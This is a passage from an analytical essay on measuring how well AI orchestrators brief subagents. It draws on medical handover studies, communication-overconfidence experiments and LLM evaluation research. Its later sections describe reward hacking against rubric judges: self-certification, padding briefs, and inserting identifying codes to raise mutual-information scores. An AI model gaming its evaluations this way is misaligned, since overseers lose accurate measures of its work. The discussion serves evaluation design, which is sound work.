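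### Asking both sides for the main point

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, questioned junior doctors at a Chicago children's hospital after their handovers. The incoming doctor listed the most important points about each patient, and the outgoing doctor predicted what would be on that list. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients. For 60% of the patients, the point that the outgoing doctor considered most important had not got across. The two doctors also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, yet both rated the handovers highly. The handovers took place in good conditions. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the doctors talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a room set aside for handovers, with senior colleagues supervising.

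The doctors could consult the written handover during the interviews, so the receiver often had the information and probably ranked other things above it. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how often information was left out. With 72 patients, its 95% interval runs from 48% to 71%. A subagent could similarly read about the test database and still treat the five-minute target as the only thing that matters.

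The doctors successfully communicated 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of plain facts. In the invoice case, "the user tried an index on the customer number and it failed" is a plain fact, while "if the query is still slow, don't index the customer number, because that has already failed" is advice. Rewording facts as advice might help a subagent, but Chang and colleagues only observed the difference. Doctors may turn a fact into a task when both sides already know it is important.

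*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* comes closer to an omission rate, because experts decided what each handover should contain. Doctors passed on 51.9% of the essential information, an omission rate of 48%, and only 37.2% of what they said was relevant. Both results are worse than the invoice brief's 33% omission rate and 80% precision. The two scores were highly correlated (R² = 0.91), so the doctors who covered more of the essentials were better at selecting what to say, rather than just saying more. However, the experts' list is open to dispute, since individual experts can differ a lot from a panel's consensus.

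### Does a fixed format prevent errors?

I-PASS is a handover programme named after the five parts it asks doctors to cover. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice export.

| Part | In a hospital | In the invoice brief |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How much damage a mistake could do |
| Patient summary | What has happened so far | The failed index |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Rewrite the query and return timings |
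| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | If the rounding changes, get the accountant's approval first |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the handover | The subagent states its plan before starting |

The format's contingency plan is a natural place for the accountant's approval, which doesn't fit naturally under any of the four headings in Anthropic's advice. But the format still has no obvious place for the test-database rule.

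Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, compared nine children's hospitals before and after they adopted I-PASS. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Each of the 14 elements the researchers checked appeared in handovers more often than before, and handovers took about as long per patient (2.5 minutes, up from 2.4).

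The main objection to such a design is that other things may have changed between the two periods. Hospitals may have been improving anyway, or staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Starmer and colleagues compared the same months of the year, and the doctors who classified incidents didn't know which period each came from. Harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the patients hadn't simply become healthier. But the nurses who collected the data did know the period. Medication errors, the largest group, hardly changed, while errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, a drop that could reflect a change in how people recorded them. Three of the nine hospitals also had no significant fall in errors, although their handovers improved.

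Randomised trials largely avoid this objection, but their results are less encouraging. In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned nine medical teams to training in a different handover format and nine to their usual practice. The trained teams handed over 62.9 patients per 1,000 patient nights, and the other teams handed over 46.9. Errors affected 4.8% of the patients handed over by the trained teams and 4.1% of those handed over by the others. With only 20 errors in total, these results are compatible with the training having any effect from halving the risk to nearly tripling it. The comparison also covers only patients whom the day team handed over, and the training changed which patients those were.

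Six children's intensive care units in Argentina switched to the I-PASS handover method in random order. Their handovers became more complete, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 patient days. The confidence interval for the change runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, which just excludes a fall as large as the 30% in the earlier hospitals. Intensive care units may have had less room to improve because their staff already check each other's work closely. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that handovers were still better on eight of nine elements after 18 months, with no significant change in readmissions.

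A required format therefore seems to make handovers more complete fairly reliably, but its benefit to patients is less certain. A template could likewise make briefs more complete without clearly improving the subagents' work, so a test should measure both. A before-and-after test would be a poor choice for models, since a harness can easily assign each subtask at random to an orchestrator with or without the template.

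### Why speakers overrate their own clarity

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, had people tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while someone else tried to name it. Listeners named 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%, according to Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* (2021). The tappers had predicted 50%, because they could hear the tune in their heads. The study is unpublished, and we probably can't infer much about briefs from its huge gap, because a rhythm without a melody carries much less information than a sentence.

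Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had speakers in 40 pairs read out ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and try to convey one meaning of each. The speakers expected to succeed more often than they did, even though they knew the sentences were ambiguous.

How much speakers overestimate their success depends on how one reads the published figures. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that when speakers thought the listener had understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. But listeners misunderstood only 39% of the sentences overall, so the sentences speakers thought were understood would have been misunderstood more often than average. The figures make more sense if 46% is the share of misunderstandings that speakers failed to notice, and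 12%, the other published figure, is the share of successes they mistook for failures. Speakers would then have expected to succeed 72% of the time, compared with an actual rate of 61%.

A larger, preregistered experiment found the same kind of overestimate. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), 120 Mandarin speakers each said 12 ambiguous phrases to a listener, who chose among four possible meanings. Listeners were right 44% of the time. The speakers expected 70%, and the listeners thought they had been right 85% of the time. Confidence correlated only weakly with which phrases listeners understood, averaging 0.23 for speakers and 0.17 for listeners. The speakers even expected Americans who knew no Chinese to understand half the phrases. The Americans got 35% right, and guessing would give 25%.

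The usual explanation is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something once we know it, but this can't be the whole explanation. Keysar and Henly also tested people who overheard the sentences and knew the intended meaning, and they didn't systematically overestimate how well listeners understood. The Mandarin listeners didn't know the intended meaning, yet they overestimated more than the speakers did. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) groups the curse of knowledge with similar errors under "Common-Ground Overestimation", the mistaken belief that the other side shares one's background.

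Some evidence for the curse of knowledge has also weakened. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven large experiments to re-estimate a related effect, in which adults' own knowledge distorts their judgement of what someone else believes, and found it less than half as large as the original study reported. That casts doubt on one explanation for the overconfidence, but not on the overconfidence itself, which the Mandarin experiment measured directly.

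### Read-back and backbrief

The usual safeguard against this overconfidence is read-back, in which the receiver repeats a message and the sender corrects any mistakes. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes a man named Y. Bassok who spelled his surname to a travel agent over the phone. The agent took the last two letters for "OK" and sent him a ticket for Y. Bass. Bassok could have corrected the mistake if the agent had read the name back.

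In a military backbrief, the receiver explains how they intend to carry out an order, so the commander can correct the plan before anyone acts on it. This is more useful for subagents than read-back, because a written brief already arrives word for word. A subagent that repeats "Rounding may need a look" reveals nothing about how it understood the sentence. If it writes "I'll run timings on the live database and tidy up the rounding", the orchestrator can see that it misunderstood the rounding instruction, and may also remember a rule against using the live database that it forgot to include. If the subagent writes only "I'll run timings", the omission stays hidden.

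We know less about how much either practice helps. Read-back became more common in the hospitals that adopted I-PASS, but the programme also included workshops, role-play and a poster campaign, so the results don't show whether read-back prevented any errors. We also can't tell from the military's use of the backbrief how many misunderstandings it catches. Doctors may need prompting to restate anything. In the *Secondary analysis*, every participant asked questions when receiving a handover, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for a single case.

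### Three measures for models

Each of these lines of research suggests a measure for orchestrators. As before, the harness should ask any questions of copies of the orchestrator and the subagent.

1. **Agreement on the main point.** The orchestrator names the most important item for the subtask, and the subagent names the most important item after reading the brief. The score is the share of briefs for which they match.
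2. **Predicted against actual understanding.** The orchestrator estimates how likely the subagent is to answer each of several questions correctly, such as "May this job change the rounding?" The subagent then answers them. The average prediction minus the share of correct answers gives the overestimate.
3. **Errors caught by restating.** The subagent states its plan and the orchestrator corrects it. The score is the share of errors in the plan that the orchestrator corrects.

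Agreement should be compared with the rate expected by chance. The invoice brief contains five items, so a subagent picking one at random would match the orchestrator's choice 20% of the time, if that choice is in the brief. If the subagent could name three items, as the incoming doctors did, chance agreement would be 60%. The two can also agree perfectly for the wrong reason. An orchestrator that has forgotten the test database might name the five-minute target, and the subagent would name it too.

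For the second measure, suppose the orchestrator predicts a 90% chance that the subagent will answer each of six questions about the invoice job correctly, and the subagent answers three correctly. The overestimate is 40 percentage points. An orchestrator that predicted 50% every time would have an overestimate of zero, but its predictions wouldn't show which three items were missing, so it couldn't use them to fix the brief. The score should therefore include how often the orchestrator predicted a correct answer on the questions the subagent got wrong.

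For the third, suppose the subagent's plan contains three errors: using the live database, building the failed index and tidying up the rounding. An orchestrator that corrects only the first two catches 67% of the errors. It should lose marks for changing steps that were fine. Someone has to identify the errors first, because scoring a restatement automatically is a separate problem. Stating a plan might improve the subagent's work even if nobody reads it. To test this, some subagents should write a plan that the harness doesn't send to the orchestrator.

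Testing whether a model can recognise a bad brief wouldn't replace any of these measures. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) used the same items to compare how well models judged wording with how well they chose it. Good judgement generally didn't predict good wording, so an orchestrator might notice a gap in another model's brief and leave the same gap in its own.

### Readers that are copies and can't reply

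Doctors share years of training, and the incoming doctor can ask questions or examine the patient. A subagent can inspect files but often can't ask the orchestrator anything, so results from one-way experiments are more relevant than results from conversations. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* also separates the two, applying its findings directly to emails and notes but only tentatively to conversation.

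Even so, being able to ask questions may help less than one would hope. In the Mandarin experiment, both people thought they had succeeded in 61% of rounds, and they were wrong in 48% of those. So in about 29% of all rounds, they misunderstood each other and neither had a reason to raise it. Models seem to have a similar problem with constraints. *AM-Bench* (2026) studied instructions from users rather than briefs, and found that unclear constraints made agents less compliant but that the agents seldom asked about them.

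A subagent may also be a copy of its orchestrator, which has no real equivalent among people. If a phrase has two meanings, a copy will probably choose the one the orchestrator had in mind. But it can't know what the user told the orchestrator about the test database. The orchestrator may assume the copy knows more than it does, a mistake people make with those close to them. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* cites earlier work in which speakers overestimated their clarity more with close friends. In *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, nurses thought some details unnecessary to pass on because the whole team saw the same patients every day. Listeners can be overconfident too. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated how well they understood a speaker more in Spanish than in a distant Chinese language.

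An easy way to test whether orchestrators behave like this is to tell half of them that the reader is a copy of themselves and the other half that it is another company's model, while using the same subagent for both. If the first group leaves more facts from the conversation out of its briefs, the orchestrators are assuming too much about what their copies know.

### Comparing human and model writers

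People change what they write when the reader is an AI. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals write instructions for the same long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI. The colleague typically got goals and the freedom to choose how to reach them. The AI got detailed steps and rules, because the writers didn't trust it to infer what they meant. One participant gave the AI everything in the colleague's version and added daily check-ins and the instruction "Never make assumptions".

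These were early adopters writing with care. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often work from vague instructions, which leaves them to decide much of how to do the work. Nobody carried out the instructions in the study by Petridis and colleagues, so it can't show whether the longer versions worked better. The study also varies the reader, but comparing orchestrators with people requires varying the writer.

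Medical studies do vary the writer, although the messages are summaries and handover notes rather than briefs. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, used a model based on Llama 2, which is now very old. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had GPT-4o write one-sentence summaries of patients. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* tested a tool in a Dutch hospital. In all three, clinicians scored the texts out of 5:

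| Study | Pairs of texts | Completeness, model | Completeness, doctor | Another score, model and doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman and colleagues | 50 | 4.00 | 4.16 | Usefulness: 4.04 and 4.36 |
| Golchini and colleagues | 99 | 3.69 | 3.25 | Usefulness for decisions: 3.88 and 3.21 |
| Dutch hospital (medians) | 292 | 4.50 | 5.00 | Conciseness: 5.00 and 4.50 |

In the Dutch hospital, the model's summaries were shorter but less complete, a difference that didn't show in the total scores, which were the same. In Hartman and colleagues' study, the model's notes scored much higher than the human notes on automatic measures of overlap with reference notes, but the doctors preferred the human notes. The model probably scored higher on overlap because the researchers had trained it on the same kind of notes as the references.

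Golchini and colleagues' study is the closest to a fair test of writers. The graders didn't know who had written each summary, and the researchers gave the model a guide to medical abbreviations partly so that its style wouldn't reveal which summaries it had written. But the graders checked both summaries against only the notes available to the model, so a true detail the doctor had learned from meeting the patient could look like an error. The doctors had also written their summaries during normal work, when interruptions are frequent. The model scored higher on every scale, but graders preferred its summary in only 56.8% of cases without a tie (interval 46.4% to 66.7%).

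None of these studies gave the texts to someone who had to act on them. *SkillsBench* (2026) included that step in a test of skills, the packaged instructions that agents load for a type of task. One agent wrote skills, and a fresh agent worked from them without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Across three set-ups, model-written skills lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with no skills, while skills curated by people raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

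Newer results on the same benchmark are closer. In *Skill∞* (2026), agents running GPT-6 Luna succeeded 45.5% of the time without skills, 42.9% with skills the model wrote for itself and 56.4% with human-curated ones. They succeeded 60.7% of the time with skills that an automatic process had built up from a generic starting point. An orchestrator usually writes a brief once, so the 42.9% is more relevant here than the 60.7%. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found much smaller differences for project instruction files. Files written by developers helped four coding agents slightly and files written by models hurt slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant.

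These comparisons favour people partly because people may have information about the task that the model lacks. A test of briefs measures how well the writer passes on what is already in the conversation, so human and model writers need the same material.

### An experiment with the same case files

No published study appears to have people and models brief the same subagents from the same material. Such an experiment could work as follows:

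1. Researchers prepare case files, each with a conversation, the relevant tool results, a subtask and a list of what the harness will load for the subagent. People who won't write any briefs draw up the answer key.
2. Experienced professionals and several models each write briefs from these files, with the same instructions and length limit. They all know that the reader is an AI that can't reply. They also predict which items it will understand.
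3. The same fixed subagents work from every brief, in fresh copies of the files, several times each.
4. Graders mark each item in the brief as intact, weakened or omitted, without knowing who wrote it. A program checks the subagents' work.

The writers should not have taken part in the original conversations, because they might remember details that aren't in the file. This removes one advantage of a human manager, who may know the accountant personally and understand why the approval matters. A separate group of writers who did take part could show how much that knowledge adds.

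Models often have a recognisable style, so hiding the author's name may not hide whether a model wrote the brief. After scoring each brief, graders should guess whether a person or a model wrote it. If there are equal numbers of human and model briefs and the graders are right much more than half the time, a second set of graders could score plain lists of the items in each brief, keeping the original wording of every constraint.

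People also need more time than models to read a long conversation, so a strict time limit would test how fast they read. Without a limit, they would write better briefs than a busy manager would. The experiment could include both conditions and record how long each person takes.

Suppose people lose the test-database rule in 20% of briefs and a model loses it in 10%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment needs about 200 independent briefs from each. Two hundred briefs from five people wouldn't be enough, because one careless writer could account for most of the losses. Having 100 people write two briefs each, on different cases, would be better.

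## Scoring a brief without an answer key

The case-file experiment needs people to write an answer key, which nobody does for everyday work. After an ordinary delegated job, we have the transcript, and we can rerun the job if the harness saved the project files. That may be enough to score the brief, depending on what we wanted the key for.

### What an answer key supplies

An answer key for the invoice job would list the information the orchestrator had (such as the test-database rule), what mattered for the subagent's work (such as the failed index, which could delay it by an hour), and the right result.

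Everything the orchestrator learned about this particular job reached it as text, so the harness can record what it knew by saving the transcript at the moment of delegation. Someone still has to interpret the transcript to list what the orchestrator knew, and two careful people may produce different lists. For example, if the user wrote that the accountant was furious the last time someone changed the rounding, one reader might record that as a constraint and another as an anecdote.

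We can estimate what mattered to the subagent by rerunning it with information added to or removed from the brief. If restoring the test-database rule changes which database the subagent opens, the rule mattered, and we can see that without knowing which database was right. Reruns miss conditions that seldom come up and information the subagent has twice. If the brief and a project file both contain the rule, deleting only one changes nothing, although deleting both would. A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that the information was relevant. Mentioning the new logo might lead the subagent to leave space for an image, and a rerun would count that as a change too.

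Neither a transcript nor a rerun shows what the correct result is. Users at two companies could have exactly the same conversation with the orchestrator, but one company's test database is a full copy of the live data, while the other's holds a tenth of the invoices and nothing in the files reveals this. A query that is fast on the smaller database may be far too slow on the live system. The transcripts and the subagents' behavior are the same at both companies, so any score calculated from them must be the same too, even though the job succeeds at the first company and fails at the second.

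Software can check many results without an answer key, for example by timing the export. But the five-minute limit came from the user, so timing the export only checks the result against the transcript. Approval from ten strong models would mean a result is probably right only if their errors were independent, and mostly they aren't.

A score can measure how faithful a brief is to the user's instructions without a full answer key, because an orchestrator that accurately passes on a mistaken instruction has still written a faithful brief. Measuring whether being faithful helped does require the full key.

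### Extracting requirements and checking the brief

The most direct method rebuilds the list of relevant items from the transcript:

1. A model other than the orchestrator reads the saved context one message at a time and lists every requirement and finding, each with the exact words it came from.
2. A program discards any item whose quoted words don't appear in the context.
3. A second pass removes items that have no bearing on the subtask or that the subagent gets from another source.
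4. A checker marks each remaining item as intact, weakened or omitted in the brief.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested a similar procedure on final decisions rather than briefs. Each invented office task asks for values for three settings, in a request that mixes two mandatory requirements with preferences, background and a withdrawn draft. An orchestrator lists the requirements, copying out each one and turning it into a formula, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. Other agents then propose values and merge them into a decision. A program tests the decision against the formulas, and an LLM checker judges it from the same list.

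With the small open model Qwen3-8B, the program caught 78.7% of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, and the LLM checker caught 59.0%. On the 28 decisions that broke nothing, the program's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the checker's. This advantage would only partly carry over to briefs, because no formula can determine whether "Rounding may need a look" still forbids anything.

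The remaining errors came from extracting the requirements. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the program let through no decision that broke a requirement. The orchestrator's own lists contained 85.1% of the true requirements, but only 70.4% of the listed items were correct, mainly because the orchestrator had recorded preferences as mandatory. Chen and colleagues also tested deliberate tampering and found that a cryptographic signature protects a list only after extraction.

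Enforcing a faulty list can also make a working system worse. With gpt-oss-20b and no tampering, 1 of 36 decisions broke a requirement when the agents received a plain structured list with no check. When the program enforced the extracted formulas, 4 of 36 decisions did, because some of the formulas were wrong.

Extraction errors distort a brief's score most when the extractor misses the same constraints the orchestrator omitted. Suppose 100 constraints apply, the orchestrator omits 20, and the extractor misses 15, leaving 85 on its list. If the extractor's misses are spread evenly, the brief lacks 17 of the 85, and the measured omission rate is still 20%. If all 15 are among the constraints the orchestrator omitted, the brief lacks only 5 of the 85, and the measured rate falls to about 6%. This overlap is most likely when the same model writes the brief and extracts the constraints.

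One safeguard is to search the context for words such as "must", "only" and "never", and flag any sentence containing them that no item covers. Chen and colleagues included a check like this in a set of tests that refused between 11% and 46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. Some of those refusals stopped real errors. But the search would miss "we already tried an index there", which contains none of these words.

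### Judging with a rubric

An LLM judge can mark the brief directly against a rubric, without the list. The judge needs to see the orchestrator's context. Otherwise it can grade only how complete the brief looks, and the invoice brief looks complete. SwarmBench reports agreement between its delegation marks and a human grader's, but a judge and a human can agree on a wrong mark if both overlooked the same rule.

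*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Scoring more briefs averages out the noise but not the bias. The biases it names include verbosity, sycophancy and self-certification. In a brief, self-certification might be a closing statement that every constraint is included.

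Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a judge credited an answer with meeting a criterion and three stronger judges all disagreed. The answers concerned medicine and science, but the commonest errors have obvious counterparts in briefs:

| Judge's error | Share of cases | What it could look like with the invoice brief |
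|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a criterion that has two | 32.9% | Credits the rule on rounding because the brief names the accountant, though it doesn't require approval |
| Matches the topic instead of the claim | 21.1% | Counts "Rounding may need a look" as the user's rule |
| Infers something the text doesn't state | 17.9% | Assumes the timings will come from the test database |
| Accepts a claim without its reason or qualifier | 16.6% | Accepts "get approval" without "before changing anything" |

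A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting each criterion into single elements should reduce the most common error, but it won't help much with topic matching, which lets a weakened constraint pass.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

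n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a ρ of 0.21 among ten judges choosing the better of two responses, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

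Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve this. The errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Frontier models' errors were nearly independent of small open models' errors (0.07), but a majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven judges was right slightly less often (91.5%) than one of the three frontier judges (93.3%). A different kind of grader may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and LLM judges tended to err on the same items.

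The choice of judge can also favour one orchestrator over another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own family, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. If an orchestrator leaves out the instruction to use the test database because it treats that as obvious, a judge from the same family may well treat it as obvious too and not penalise the omission.

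### Testing what a reader understands

A reader test gives a fresh model only the brief and checks what it understood. The method comes from research on summaries. *QuestEval* (2021) scores a summary without a human-written reference. It has models write and answer questions, and some questions count more than others. *MQAG* (2023) uses multiple-choice questions to check whether a summary is consistent with its source. Questions drawn from the source can reveal what the summary left out, and those drawn from the summary can reveal claims the source doesn't support.

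To score a brief, a model with the orchestrator's context writes questions, such as "Which database may this job use?", and their answers. The reader answers from the brief alone and may say that the brief doesn't answer the question. With one question per item, the reader should get three of six right from the invoice brief. However, a reader with no brief might get two right by guessing that the columns should stay as they are and that it should return the code. If so, the brief supplied only one of the four answers the reader couldn't guess.

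The result depends on who writes the questions, because a question about the logo would penalise the orchestrator for leaving the logo out. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) report in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* that existing reference-free metrics correlate poorly with human judgements of relevance, especially for long documents, and an orchestrator's context can be very long. A question can also act as a warning. "May this job use the live database?" suggests that the answer is no, so a model that answers cautiously may still open the database when nobody asks.

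The reader can instead state its plan, as in a backbrief, and a checker can compare the plan with the orchestrator's context. This avoids leading questions, but a short plan can still hide an omission.

In another version, the reader lists what it would ask before starting, and a model with the context answers what it can. Each question that model can answer points to something the orchestrator could have included. The test takes little compute, but it misses gaps the reader doesn't suspect, such as the failed index. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents after compaction.

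### Comparing what the subagent does

We can also score a brief by action divergence, which is the difference between how a subagent behaves with only the brief and how it behaves with the full context. *FOCUS* (2026) applies this idea to compressed histories, which should predict an agent's future behaviour about as well as the full history does. When we test briefs, the subagent should get the brief in both cases. Otherwise, with the full conversation, it might start on a different task mentioned there, such as the logo.

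Suppose the new query changes how some amounts round. With the full context, the subagent asks for approval in 90% of runs, and with the brief alone in 20%. With only two possible actions, the total variation distance is simply the difference, 0.70. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio of the probabilities instead:

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 1.15 nats

For an ideal reader, the average of this figure over many jobs is the lost information I(Y; H | M). Either measure shows that the brief has lost something that affects whether the subagent asks, and we didn't need to know whether asking was right. We do need to know that to interpret the number:

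| Asks with full context | Asks with brief alone | Distance | KL divergence (nats) | If asking is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 1.15 | The brief made things worse |
| 20% | 90% | 0.70 | 1.36 | The brief made things better |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | Both versions usually do well |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | Both versions usually err |

In the last row, the subagent mostly ignores the accountant's condition even when it can read the user's own words. The divergence is zero, so the brief gets a perfect score even if it omits the condition. The second row is realistic too, because the model in Anchan and Sen's ledger tests failed more often with the full history than with a short note.

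Estimating the divergence takes repeated runs. If the subagent asks in 18 of 20 runs with the full context and 4 of 20 with the brief, the 95% interval for the distance is about 0.48 to 0.92. Even with identical set-ups, two batches of 20 runs of a subagent that asks half the time will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. If the subagent never asks in the runs with the brief, the estimated KL divergence is infinite, so the plain distance is easier to use.

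Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SuffiCE*, get an estimate from a single run. They study compaction summaries written by small open models. After writing a summary, the agent continues for a few turns with its full context, and the researchers record those actions, σ. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to take exactly these actions if it had read the summary instead:

score = log P(σ | summary) − log P(σ | full context)

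In the approval example, a recorded run scores ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) = −1.50 if the subagent asks and ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) = +2.08 if it doesn't. Weighted 90 to 10, these average −1.15, the negative of the KL divergence. The method is therefore right on average, but the score from a single replay can have the wrong sign. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers. Xue and colleagues average over all the tokens in an action, so one decisive choice may barely affect the score among hundreds of routine ones.

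Other measures of behaviour need neither a key nor token probabilities. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares how an agent continues from the same saved state when given either the raw history or a summary. The summary led to 0.108 more blocked or failed actions at the first step, based on the software's error messages.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this at 197 compressions in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, with nine continuations per version. The summary made the remaining work longer at 151 of them, but by more than five steps at only 12. They also measured success, which did require the benchmark's answer key. Of 130 compressions in successful runs, 27 had lowered the chance of success, and studying only failed runs would have missed them.

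Some divergence is harmless, because a subagent may write a different query that is just as good. It therefore makes sense to compare a few consequential actions, such as which database the subagent opens, whether it asks for approval and how many steps it takes. But someone has to decide which actions are consequential, and that decision reintroduces a small part of the answer key.

### Scoring briefs by what they predict

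Peer prediction scores one participant's answer by how well it helps to predict another's. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a separate model called the expert estimates the probability of B's answer before and after reading A's. A's score is

log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose orchestrators A and B brief the same job, and the expert gives a 30% chance that B's brief includes the test-database rule. The expert then reads A's brief, which includes the rule, and raises the chance to 90%. If B's brief does have the rule, A gains ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 1.10. Now suppose neither brief has the rule. Reading A's brief raises the expert's probability that B's lacks it from 70% to, say, 85%, so A gains ln(0.85 ÷ 0.7) = 0.19 for making the same omission as B.

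Peer prediction was designed to deter lying. Qiu and colleagues state that if everyone shares the same expectations, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing only their own answers, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. In their tests on exam-style questions, LLM judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times. The theorems don't cover collusion. A more ordinary problem for briefs is that two orchestrators can honestly overlook the same rule.

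Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, have a model decide whether two texts came from the same source. If it recognises 80% of the true pairs and rejects 90% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, which is a lower bound on a form of mutual information. They tested translations, summaries and peer reviews. Pairs of faithful texts outscored pairs with one degraded text 73% of the time on average, where 50% would be chance. The same model reached only 66% as a judge, even with a reference to consult. Without a reference, it preferred the degraded texts in three of the ten sets.

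*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the second participant with more runs of the first. To score a brief this way, one would have the same orchestrator brief the same conversation again. If a critic finds that the two briefs don't match, the score is −1. If they match, the critic compares the original with the orchestrator's briefs for randomly chosen conversations until it finds a match, and the score is the number of briefs drawn minus one. If there are four equally common kinds of job and the briefs always identify the kind, a match takes four draws on average, so the average score is 3. An orchestrator that writes "Be careful with the data" every time scores 0, because the first draw always matches.

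The average is an unbiased estimate of how much the briefs reveal about which conversation they came from. But "monthly invoice export" may already identify the conversation, in which case omitting the test database wouldn't lower the score. Mentioning the logo may even raise it, because the logo is distinctive. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge the same weakness in their method. They didn't test it against writers who add as much detail from the source as possible, whether useful or not.

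A possible remedy is to write pairs of conversations that differ in only one respect. For example, the user restricts the job to the test database in one copy and allows the live database in the other. The orchestrator writes a brief for each copy, and a critic guesses which brief belongs to which. If the critic is right only half the time over many pairs, the briefs aren't conveying the restriction. Someone has to write the pairs, but scoring the briefs doesn't require knowing how the job should turn out.

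### When the score becomes a training target

A score that ranks orchestrators well may stop doing so once developers train an orchestrator to raise it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better judge reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

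*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same pattern over time. The training judge's score keeps rising, while a stronger judge's score rises and then falls by as much as 22 points on one set of questions. A constant bias couldn't cause this, because it would change every score by the same amount and leave the shape of the curve the same.

Even a reliable judge can't make up for gaps in the rubric. When a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria were met by including something. A rubric that lists constraints a brief should mention would probably have the same effect and produce long briefs that mention everything.

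Action divergence has an even simpler loophole, because an agent that copies its entire history gets a perfect score. Xue and colleagues therefore subtract a length penalty, which starts at a set number of tokens and grows steadily to a maximum of 1. They also keep the reward for completing the task. Agents trained on all three outperformed agents trained with compaction and the task reward alone by 2.6 to 7.3 percentage points. So a score without an answer key can be useful in training, at least when agents are also rewarded for completing the task.

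Orchestrators could raise mutual-information scores with text that is useless to a subagent. When Robertson and Koyejo inserted short codes derived from the source into the texts, scores rose by 0.11 but became worse at distinguishing good texts from bad ones. An orchestrator trained on such a score might learn to end every brief with a code that identifies the conversation.

### Calibrating on planted constraints

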